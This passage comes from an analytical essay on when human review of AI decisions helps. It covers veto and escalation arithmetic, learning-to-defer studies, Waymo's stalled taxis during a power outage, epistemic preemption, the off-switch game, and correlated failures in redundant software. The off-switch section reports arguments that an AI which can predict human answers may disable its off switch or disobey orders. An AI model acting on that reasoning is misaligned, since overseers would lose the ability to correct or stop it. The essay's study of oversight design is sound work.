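| Common errors: e = 1%, c = 30%, f = 5% | 300 | 4,950 | 16.5 |
| Rare errors: e = 0.1%, c = 5%, f = 5% | 5 | 4,995 | 999 |

The catch rate is lower in the rare-error example because people tend to notice a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The break-even ratio is about 60 times as high as in the common-error example. A factor of ten comes from the AI's improvement and a factor of six from the person's lower catch rate.

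In the rare-error example, the veto is never the best choice, even when L is more than 999 times B. The person objects to 5% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones, so blocking 5% of actions at random would work equally well. If L were more than 999 times B, the AI's actions would do more harm than good on average, so it would be better not to use the AI at all.

With common errors, the veto is the best choice when L is between 16.5 and about 134 times B. Below that range the AI should act alone, and above it nobody should use the AI, even with the veto. The range exists only if the person objects to a larger share of wrong actions than of right ones (c > f), and it widens as the difference between those shares grows.

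Because the break-even ratio depends on f divided by c, halving the false alarms helps as much as doubling the catches. Reviewers who object only when they feel sure may therefore be more useful than vigilant ones, if this reduces their false alarms by a larger proportion than their catches. If each review also takes time worth 1% of B, the break-even ratios rise to about 20 and 1,199.

### Override and escalation

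Under a veto, a person's mistaken objection loses only the benefit of the blocked action. Under a two-way override, the person's choice replaces the AI's. If there are only two possible actions, a mistaken objection replaces a right action with a wrong one, for a loss of B + L, and a sound objection does the reverse, for a gain of B + L. Because the gain and loss are the same size, B + L cancels out, and the override adds value only if e × c > (1 − e) × f. The person therefore has to correct more errors than they introduce, however harmful the errors are.

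Under escalation, an objection sends the case to a further examination. If each examination uses resources worth K and always finds the right answer, escalation gains B + L for each error caught and loses K for each objection, sound or not. The next table compares the rules when L is 20 times B and K is a tenth of B. It shows the change from letting the AI act alone, in units of B per 100,000 cases.

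| Rule | Common errors | Rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | +1,050 | −4,895 |
| Two-way override | −97,650 | −104,790 |
| Escalation to a perfect second look | +5,775 | −395 |
| Escalation to a second look that is right 90% of the time | −5,250 | −10,895 |
| Veto only if that 90% second look confirms the objection | +4,380 | −910 |

With common errors, the AI acting alone would produce a net benefit of 79,000. The two-way override turns this into a net loss, even though it uses the same objections as the veto.

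A perfect second look beats a veto whenever K is less than B, because a veto gives up B at every objection, while escalation gives up K and obtains B. But if the examiner who takes the second look has the final say and is right only 90% of the time, escalation does worse than no check. When AI errors are common, the AI is right in 4,950 of the 5,250 cases the person objects to, or 94.3%, so the examiner has to be more accurate than that on these cases. When AI errors are rare, the examiner has to be right more than 99.9% of the time. Sending disputes to a more senior person is therefore not enough to make escalation safe.

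The same 90% examiner is much more useful with a limited role. If an action stops only when both the reviewer and the examiner object, the pair blocks 495 correct actions instead of 4,950 and still catches 270 of the 300 errors, assuming that the examiner's mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. Approval from either person is enough, so the two are in parallel with each other, and the pair is in series with the AI. Sah and Stiglitz show that mixing parallel and series checks can accept more good projects and fewer bad ones than a single judge, and that enough layers would screen perfectly if evaluation were free. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* also finds that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient.

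### Letting a model choose the cases

The rules above all require a person to look at every proposal. In learned deferral, by contrast, a model decides some cases itself and sends the others to a person, whose answer is final. Older methods let a model decline to answer when it was unsure, and assumed the same penalty for every case it passed on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that the choice to defer should also depend on the person's weaknesses. For example, if a model is bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment but the doctor is even worse, the model should decide these cases despite its doubts.

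Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express this as a simple rule for when all errors cost the same: defer if the person's probability of being right on this case is at least as high as the model's. To learn the rule, their model treats "defer" as one more possible answer. In each training example, the model gets credit for choosing the true answer, and also for choosing "defer" if the person's recorded answer was correct. The training loss is

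−log q(true answer) − [person was right] × log q(defer),

where q is the share of its total confidence that the model gives to an option, and the bracket equals one if the person was right and zero otherwise. Suppose the person is right on a certain kind of case with probability m. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the share for "defer" becomes m/(1 + m), and the share for each answer becomes that answer's probability of being correct divided by 1 + m. The largest share then goes to whichever choice is most likely to be right.

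On small photographs from ten categories, this method was right 96.29% of the time when paired with a simulated person who was right 95.22% of the time alone. The model classified about half of the images itself and got 99.2% of those right. A simpler method, which estimated the model's and the person's confidence separately and followed whichever was more confident, was right 95.09% of the time, no better than the person alone.

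Medical studies have also found gains from dividing cases between an AI and a radiologist. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* used past mammograms to simulate a system in which the AI decided only the cases where its confidence was high. On its own, the AI detected fewer cancers than a radiologist and raised more false alarms. When it decided 63.0% of cases and left the rest to the radiologist, the detection rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's alone, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 1.0 point higher. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a model that graded liver scarring passed 36 of 192 patients to a radiologist, and the grading improved for 23 of them.

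In the photograph and mammogram studies, the person was a strong judge. With a much weaker person, the model should rarely defer, and it may fail to recognise the few cases where the person would do better. Deferral also does not protect against confident errors. Suppose the AI that is right 99% of the time on nine tenths of cases defers only the uncertain tenth. Its confident errors, 0.9% of all cases, then never reach the person. A veto would give the person a chance to catch some of them.

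The training requires a record of the person's decisions in cases where somebody knows the right answer. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists this requirement as a limitation of the whole approach, along with the assumption that the person is always available. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) adds that these methods usually assume fixed human behaviour. It also has no tests on real expert answers.

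Human accuracy changes, sometimes within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their false alarm rate was therefore about 1.6 times as high by late morning. If false alarms against an AI rose by as much and the catch rate stayed the same, the break-even ratio for a veto would also rise by a factor of about 1.6.

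Mou and colleagues trained a system to track such changes using the person's recent results. In simulations based on three real annotators whose accuracy drifted, it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than standard deferral, and the gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers. But the system learns how well the person is doing only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring because the person is tired, it gets no evidence that the person has recovered. A system that underestimates its reviewer's accuracy could therefore gradually stop deferring to the reviewer.

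In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) object that deferral wastes information, because either the person or the model decides and the other's opinion goes unused. They propose asking the person for input on selected cases and feeding it into a second model, which makes the decision. This seems to suit a weaker judge better, who may notice something useful without being able to settle the case.

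People can also handle only so many cases at a time, so *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a limit for each batch of cases, such as a day's work. It notes that a workload balanced over a month may not be balanced every day, and a reviewer with time to spare on average can still be overloaded on some days.

### When stopping does the harm

A veto is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and the same is true of an escalation rule that delays an action until somebody answers. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and its traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes asked a human to confirm first, a precaution from the early days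 of the service. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's own data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

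Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. Simple queue arithmetic supports his view. If staff can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive, 120 cars are waiting after an hour, and the next one will wait 12 minutes. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse, and notes that some stopped cars were blocking others. A review system that handles scattered requests well can therefore fail when one event triggers requests from every car at once.

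We can add the harm of stopping to the break-even rule. If each stop costs D, a sound veto saves only L − D, and a wrongful one costs B + D. The veto then pays when

e × c × (L − D) > (1 − e) × f × (B + D).

In the common-error example, L has to exceed 16.5 times B plus 17.5 times D. That threshold is 16.5 times B if a stop does no harm, and 34 times B if a stop does as much harm as a successful action does good. With rare errors, L has to exceed 999 times B plus 1,000 times D. D can also rise when many stops happen at once, because hundreds of taxis waiting at a junction can block a fire engine, while a single waiting taxi is only a nuisance.

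It is hard to say whether Waymo's confirmation rule was a mistake overall, because the company's account omits how often staff corrected a car. Waymo has since relaxed the rule. Its director of product management told the city that cars at dark signals no longer need to contact remote staff during a regional outage. California will also penalise companies whose driverless taxis stop and block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

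A defender of the veto can reply that the fault lay in where the cars stopped. A car that waits at the kerb does far less harm than one that waits in a traffic lane, and Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park. Smith has long argued that pausing in an active lane should not count as reaching a safe state. A good default is easy to reverse, and the case for a veto is strongest when the action is irreversible but the delay does no lasting harm. For example, a bank that holds a suspicious transfer for an hour usually loses very little if the transfer is genuine, because the money still arrives.

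Organisations can also limit review to high-stakes actions. Suppose that in the common-error example, L is 50 times B for a tenth of the actions and twice B for the rest. Over 100,000 cases, giving reviewers a veto over every action loses 2,910 times B compared with the AI alone. Limiting the veto to the high-stakes tenth gains 1,005 times B. It also cuts the reviewers' work to a tenth, which leaves them time to handle a sudden rush of cases.

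This doesn't help in the rare-error example, because objections that are no better than random don't improve when the stakes are higher. It also requires knowing in advance which actions are dangerous. If the AI sorts them, it may mistake a dangerous action for a routine one, and then nobody reviews that action.

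## Deferring to a judge who knows more

A veto or an escalation rule can help only if the person objects more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. With a capable enough AI, there is a theoretical reason to doubt that they will. If the AI has all the person's information and draws the right conclusions from it, the person's verdict is a less accurate reading of evidence the AI has already used. An objection would then show that the case confuses people, but it would not show that the AI has made a mistake.

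### When a verdict adds nothing

We can state this as a condition: once we know the AI's verdict and its confidence, learning the person's verdict does not change the probability that the AI is wrong. In symbols,

P(AI wrong | AI's verdict, AI's confidence, person's verdict) = P(AI wrong | AI's verdict, AI's confidence).

Among cases where the AI gives the same verdict with the same confidence, the person is as likely to object to a right answer as to a wrong one.

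A human check can look useful and still meet this condition. Take the AI that is right 99% of the time on nine tenths of cases and 59% of the time on the rest, and that reports which are which. Suppose the person can sense only that a case is difficult, and objects to 10% of the easy cases and half of the difficult ones, whether or not the AI is right. In 1,000 cases, they object to 21 of the AI's 50 errors and 119 of its 950 correct answers, so the conditional catch rate is 43% and the false alarm rate only 12%. But the AI's confidence already identifies the 100 difficult cases, which contain 41 of the 50 errors, and within that group the person is as likely to object to a correct answer as to an error. A fair test of a human check therefore has to compare cases in which the AI was equally confident.

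Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove a version of the argument. They call the person's observations redundant if they add no information about the situation beyond what the AI has observed. If so, and if the person and the AI want the same outcome, there is a best joint policy in which the AI never asks the person. This holds even if the AI is wrong quite often, as long as the person couldn't have corrected it.

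The most obvious way for the condition to fail is that the person knows something the AI doesn't. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an AI has some code for deleting files, and only the AI can tell whether the code suits an old or a new operating system. Only the person knows which system the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Old code | New code |
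|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

Acting alone, the AI can earn 0.5 on average by running old code. If it always asks, and the person answers without knowing which code the AI has, it earns 1 on average. The best policy is to run old code immediately and ask only about new code, which earns 1.75 on average. So a person who can't read code can more than triple the value of the AI's work by knowing one fact about the computer.

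The condition also fails if the AI has the same information as the person but reasons badly with it. In the neuroscience study by Yáñez and colleagues, for example, people and models read the same abstracts, and the people's answers still improved the combined result.

Finally, the AI's confidence may be right on average but wrong for some kinds of cases. Suppose an AI reports 99% confidence on each of 1,100 scans and makes 11 errors, as its confidence implies. If 100 of the scans come from a new machine and account for 10 of the errors, a technician who objects to every scan from that machine catches 10 of the 11 errors without reading any scans. The AI may have the machine's name on file and still fail to take it into account.

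Better models should make fewer errors in reasoning and confidence. A weaker human checker may still know things the AI doesn't, because private knowledge depends on what each party can observe rather than on how capable it is. This seems the most durable reason to keep a weaker human check, although an organisation can remove the advantage by giving the AI access to the same records and sensors.

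### Should a layperson's own reasons count?

Philosophers disagree about the similar question of what laypeople should do with their own reasons once an expert has given a verdict. On the preemption view, the expert's verdict replaces those reasons. On the total-evidence view, which Jennifer Lackey defends, the verdict is very strong evidence, but the layperson adds it to the evidence they already have.

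In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann argues for preemption with the example of a pupil who learns from a teacher that Einstein discovered that simultaneity is not absolute. The pupil's everyday experience counts against this, but Einstein had everyday experience too and weighed it better than the pupil could. If the pupil weighs it again, their belief will move away from a judgement they recognise as superior, probably because they have counted the same evidence twice or weighed it wrongly. A Social Science Research Council notice of Grundmann's book on expert authority credits Joseph Raz, Arnon Keren and Linda Zagzebski, among others, with shaping the preemption view.

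Grundmann's argument applies only when the layperson has no reason to think that they hold relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the expert's field, or that the evidence permits several equally rational answers. The first condition is close to the no-added-information condition, so even a strict believer in preemption would let a reviewer object based on evidence the AI hasn't seen.

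The two views differ when an expert's verdict sounds absurd. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey objects that if the doctor's verdict replaces all the patient's reasons, the patient has no reason left to reject it. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks this reply fails because it relies on the medical reasons that the verdict has replaced. He compares those reasons to the impression that objects under a red lamp are red, which, however vivid, is no evidence of their colour once we know about the lamp.

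Grundmann's own solution is that an expert's verdict replaces only the layperson's reasons from within the expert's field. The patient may still reason that they would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors ever gave them, which suggests that most doctors would disagree. A layperson can also point out a logical contradiction or a conflict with another science. Grundmann considers eight absurd verdicts and finds that laypeople can reject six of them on such grounds. The other two are harder to reject if the layperson lives in an isolated community and can't find out what other experts think. Grundmann accepts that it could then be rational to follow the prescription for 4,000 pills, which many people would think refutes the view.

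He argues in defence that expert verdicts that sound absurd are often true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another that hides nothing. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet about 85% of people don't switch. A reviewer who rejected whatever seemed obviously wrong would reject the correct answer here.

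This matters when a human reviewer checks only for gross errors, letting through any output that doesn't look absurd. On the total-evidence view, such a check is legitimate, and its value depends on how often correct outputs look absurd. Suppose 20% of an AI's errors look absurd to the reviewer, and 0.1% of its correct outputs do. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, an absurd-looking output is wrong 67% of the time. If the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the figure is 17%, so most absurd-looking outputs are correct.

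On the preemption view, the reviewer needs a reason from outside the AI's field of expertise to reject its judgment. A pharmacist could not reject the AI's dose because it seemed high, but could reject it because the record gives the patient's weight as 700 kilograms. That rule would probably cut false alarms, but it would also forbid some sound objections that the reviewer can't support with an outside reason. It also assumes there is strong evidence of the AI's expertise. Grundmann grants that when such evidence is weak, a layperson's own reasons keep some of their weight, and a newly released model has a short track record.

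Other critics think preemption discards too much. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) objects that even a layperson who already agrees with the expert, perhaps for the same reasons, would have to give those reasons up. Nick Leonard argues that the opinions of "epistemic apprentices" should sometimes count too. A reviewer who is competent but less accurate than the AI is in the same position. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises the problem of experts who exploit people's trust. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) proposes, as a compromise, treating experts as authorities or as advisers depending on the circumstances.

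The dispute matters less than it seems for the design of a human check, because preemption concerns what the reviewer should believe, and an organisation can still use the reviewer's opinion as evidence. Grundmann himself says that if 1,000 laypeople, each slightly better than chance, independently agree on a calculation, they outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. (With the log-odds weights, 55 people who are each right 51% of the time would be enough.) Each of them should privately defer to the expert, but their original answers are still informative. An organisation that wants that information has to collect people's answers before they see the AI's.

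### The off-switch game

Computer scientists have studied the same question from the AI's side, asking when an AI that wants to help a person would let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person's decision. The action is worth U to the person, and stopping is worth zero. The AI tries to maximise the person's benefit but is uncertain about U.

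If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. The benefit to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18 on average, because the user accepts 60% of the time, with an average benefit of 30, and otherwise loses nothing.

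Real people make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who is more likely to err when little is at stake. They assume that the AI's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which it rises as the action gets better. P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person overruling the AI for a reason, and the second is what the AI would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The first term shrinks as the AI becomes more certain, so at some point an imperfect person is no longer worth asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car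 that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

A simpler example shows where the change happens. Suppose an action is worth +1 if good and −10 if bad, and the person misjudges 10% of good actions and 10% of bad ones. If the action has probability p of being bad, acting immediately is worth (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. If the system defers to the person, 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones go ahead, so deferring is worth 0.9(1 − p) − p, or 0.9 − 1.9p.

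| Chance that the action is bad | Acting immediately | Deferring to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.450 | 0.805 |
| 1.1% | 0.879 | 0.879 |
| 0.5% | 0.945 | 0.891 |

Deferring helps when the chance of a bad action is 5% and hurts when it is 0.5%. The break-even point is 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1%, as the break-even inequality for a veto also implies. This point is lower if the person is more careful. If they erred only 1% of the time, deferring would help until the chance of a bad action fell to 0.1%.

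Neth points out that hearing a person's verdict is different from being bound by it. When the chance of a bad action is 0.5%, an objection raises it to 4.3%, but acting is still worth 0.52 on average, so an AI that was free to choose would act despite the objection. Neth also shows that if the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, the AI does better to book without asking if more than about 1.2% of the user's answers are misleading.

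That is a serious problem if the AI decides when to ask, because it then relies on its own estimate of the risk. If it puts the chance of a bad action at 0.5% when it is really 5%, it acts without asking and loses 0.355 per action compared with deferring. If it puts the chance at 5% when it is really 0.5%, it asks unnecessarily and loses only 0.055. So if more than about 13% of the actions that the AI rates at 0.5% really carry a 5% risk, and the AI can't tell which, it is better to make it ask about all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly conclude that an overconfident AI will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

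Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study an AI that receives a series of orders from a person who knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. An AI that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, and then does what best satisfies them, does better on average than one that carries out every order, mistakes included. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, this advantage grew over time as the AI obeyed less.

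The result reverses if the AI's model of the person leaves out something they care about. The AI then disobeys too often and can do worse than if it had just followed orders. Including irrelevant features in the model does much less harm and makes the AI more obedient. Milli and colleagues suggest that the AI obey for an initial period and check how often its own model would have led it to follow a first order. If this happens too rarely, the model is probably missing something, and the AI should keep obeying. In simulations with missing features, an AI that did this for ten orders outperformed one that relied on its model from the start. They advise erring on the side of obedience for now, and letting AI systems decide when to follow orders only in the long term.

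In both models, the person starts with an advantage because they know what they want and the AI has to find out. The models therefore give stronger support for asking people about their preferences than for asking a weaker judge whether a scan shows a tumour or a program contains a fault.

### An AI that can predict the answer

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the person's advantage would not last even on questions of preference. Scott Alexander explains the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI that is unsure what people want does better to stay on, learn everything it can about their preferences and act on them than to let people switch it off. Once it can predict what they would say, it gains nothing by asking. If it can foresee reaching that point, it already has a reason to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and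 colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this possibility out, because the person's decision is the only source of information about U. With other sources, they write, an AI might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

Russell's main reply is that a properly designed AI would remain uncertain, so it would be cautious and ask before doing anything that wasn't guaranteed to be harmless. He thinks Yudkowsky's argument requires an AI that is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out the true goal from the start. He adds that if the AI's final picture of human preferences were only 0.1% off, people would still do far better than they could on their own. Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop asking when no further evidence seems worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain, and that its best guess could then be disastrously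 wrong. Alexander thinks the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct.

Russell also notes that an AI which is certain of the person's decision is indifferent between asking and acting. That is a weak guarantee, since any disadvantage to asking, however small, would make the AI prefer to act, and Garber and colleagues point out that the off-switch results depend on free human feedback. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead studies when to apply limited human oversight, and does not rely on the AI being uncertain about what people want.

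Yudkowsky's argument shows that the AI may have no use for the person's answer, but the people responsible for the AI may still need it. In the worked example, an AI that predicted the person's verdicts perfectly and obeyed its predictions would earn the same 0.805 at a 5% risk without asking. If it failed to predict half of the person's sound objections, it would earn only 0.58. People who can't see how the AI makes its predictions can't tell which of these AIs they have without asking the person in at least a sample of cases. They would also have to enforce the check from outside, because an AI that relies on its own predictions has no reason to preserve the check.

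## Redundancy in engineering: models and experiments

Making an AI wait for a person's verdict does not make the person notice what the AI missed. Software engineers faced the same problem when they began using programs to check one another. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs to the same specification, the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority output. Supporters expected teams that worked separately to make different mistakes, much as Radpour expects of people and language models. The idea was in use by the mid-1980s on the Airbus A310, which ran two programs to control its wing flaps and slats and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much.

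### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the expectation directly. (Nancy Leveson later objected that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers.) Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. They debugged their own programs, which then had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different 200 so that the test would not remove the same faults from all of them.

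Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs, which they estimated to represent about 20 years of operation. For each input, they compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

The programs were very reliable individually. Over the million tests, six never failed, the average one failed about 700 times, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, whereas their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests if failures were independent. Three or more failed together in 704 tests, which would be expected less than once under independence.

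Similar training doesn't explain the overlap, because in the preliminary analysis every common fault turned up at both universities. The results for individual pairs are striking. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Suppose we had used one of three less reliable programs from Irvine to check it:

| Program used as the check | Its own failures in a million tests | Version 8's failures on which it was right |
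|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 936 | 0 of 323 |
| Version 26 | 883 | 213 of 323 (66%) |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 287 of 323 (89%) |

Version 20 was right more than 99.9% of the time and had a conditional catch rate of zero. The least reliable program of all 27 would have caught most of the same errors. (Two different wrong outputs would still raise an alarm.)

These pairs are extreme. Across all the failures, when one program failed, another picked at random was right about 98% of the time. So a check can be useful even when the hypothesis of independent failures is rejected. Majority votes among three programs failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program and about one if failures had been independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain that people often cite only the negative half of this result.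 They add that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some of the others were ordinary slips, such as a wrong array index that caused 1,297 failures in one program. The shared faults tended to be more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Several overlooked one of the two ways three points on a straight line can form an angle. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may catch the random slips but leave the misconceptions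 that people share.

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They said the programs were casual classroom work and had been tested too little, and they thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare.

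In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had not tested whether its programs failed independently. Counting identical faults does not test this, because programs can fail on the same input through faults that look unrelated. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification left less room for diversity than their own because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. A later NASA-led study, in which Kelly took part, used 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected independence. The critics were right that Knight and Leveson's programs were short and written by students, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had used.

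### Some cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate development need not produce separate failures. They imagine the whole population of programs that teams might write for a task. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. If two teams work entirely separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

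P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The probability that both programs fail is the square of the mean difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Independent failures would give only the first term. A variance can't be negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard. When difficulty varies, a failure by one program is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a failure by the other more likely.

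The effect can be large. Suppose that two judges each miss 1% of easy cases and half of the hard ones, and that a tenth of cases are hard:

| | Share of cases | Each judge misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard cases | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All cases | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

If the judges' errors were independent, both would miss the same case 0.35% of the time (the average miss rate of 5.9%, squared), and each would catch 94% of the other's misses. Instead, they miss the same case about seven times as often, and each catches 57% of the other's misses. Neither judge has influenced the other, and their errors are independent within each row of the table. The correlation arises because both judges' miss rates vary from row to row. Keeping a reviewer from seeing the AI's answer stops the answer from influencing the reviewer, but it doesn't remove this correlation.

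Eckhardt and Lee calculated that, in one hypothetical population of programs, 17 versions were needed to bring the chance of failure below one in a billion. Five would have been enough if the versions failed independently. If more than half of all programs would fail on a given input, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong, as with the misleading problems that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe.

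As an AI improves, the share of its misses that a human check catches can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which cases the AI improves on. Suppose a person has the miss rates in the table and an AI starts with the same ones. If the AI becomes ten times better on every case, the person still catches 57% of its misses. If it stops missing easy cases but still misses half of the hard ones, the catch rate falls to 50%. If it improves only on the hard cases, so that it misses 1% everywhere, the catch rate rises to 94%. The worry is that the AI's last errors will be on the cases people find hardest, which seems likely enough where the AI learned from human answers.

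### Different methods and different hard cases

Two judges who work in different ways may not find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to allow for this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each development method now has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate for methods A and B is

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

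A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose both judges still miss half of their own hard tenth and 1% of everything else, but the two tenths don't overlap. In each hard tenth, the judges both miss the same case 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% of the time. In the remaining 80% of cases, they both miss 0.01%. The total is about 0.11%, less than a third of the 0.35% expected if their misses were independent, and each judge now catches 98% of the other's misses.

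This is the best theoretical support for the argument for a weaker human check. If an AI misses 5.9% of cases, given the hard and easy cases in the first table, a second AI with the same average miss rate and the same hard cases would catch 57% of its misses. A person who missed 42% of both the easy and the hard cases would catch 58%. That person would miss about seven times as many cases as the second AI but catch at least as many of the first AI's misses, though they would probably also change more of its correct answers.

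But the example assumes that the person finds the AI's hard cases no harder than the rest. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different partner can still be a bad choice if it is so much less reliable that it often fails on the other's hard cases too. They also report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between the two universities' programs. A different experiment found a negative correlation, but researchers had planted the errors, and the review calls that case rather contrived. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, consider it debatable whether anyone can make two methods different enough to get a negative correlation in practice. Even if somebody did, they think it unlikely that anyone could be certain of it for a particular pair.

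*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. For instance, if two programs go through the same tests, their developers will remove the faults those tests reveal, but both programs may keep the faults they can't reveal. Similarly, a reviewer who learned the job by studying an AI's corrected outputs could miss the same errors as the AI.

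### Common causes

In the difficulty models, each judge fails separately on a hard case, whereas in a common-cause failure, one event or condition defeats several safeguards together. For example, a flood may stop two pumps, or a faulty sensor may cause two programs to give the same wrong command.

Engineers often handle this with the beta factor, which the reliability engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from causes which also disable its partner. If each of two components fails with a small probability p, then

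P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each component fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 5%, both fail about 51 times in a million demands, compared with once in a million if β were zero. Almost all the remaining risk comes from common causes, so diversifying the components or adding more achieves little until those causes are addressed.

The same idea can be applied to an AI and a person who checks its work. Let β be the share of the AI's errors whose cause also keeps the person from noticing them, and m the share of the other errors that the person misses. The conditional catch rate is (1 − β)(1 − m). If β is 20% and m is 30%, the person catches 56% of the AI's errors. If a second reviewer also misses 30% of the other errors, independently of the first, the rate rises to 73%, and a third such reviewer raises it to 78%. Adding more reviewers cannot raise the rate above 80% if they all rely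 on the same scan, summary or mistaken instructions.

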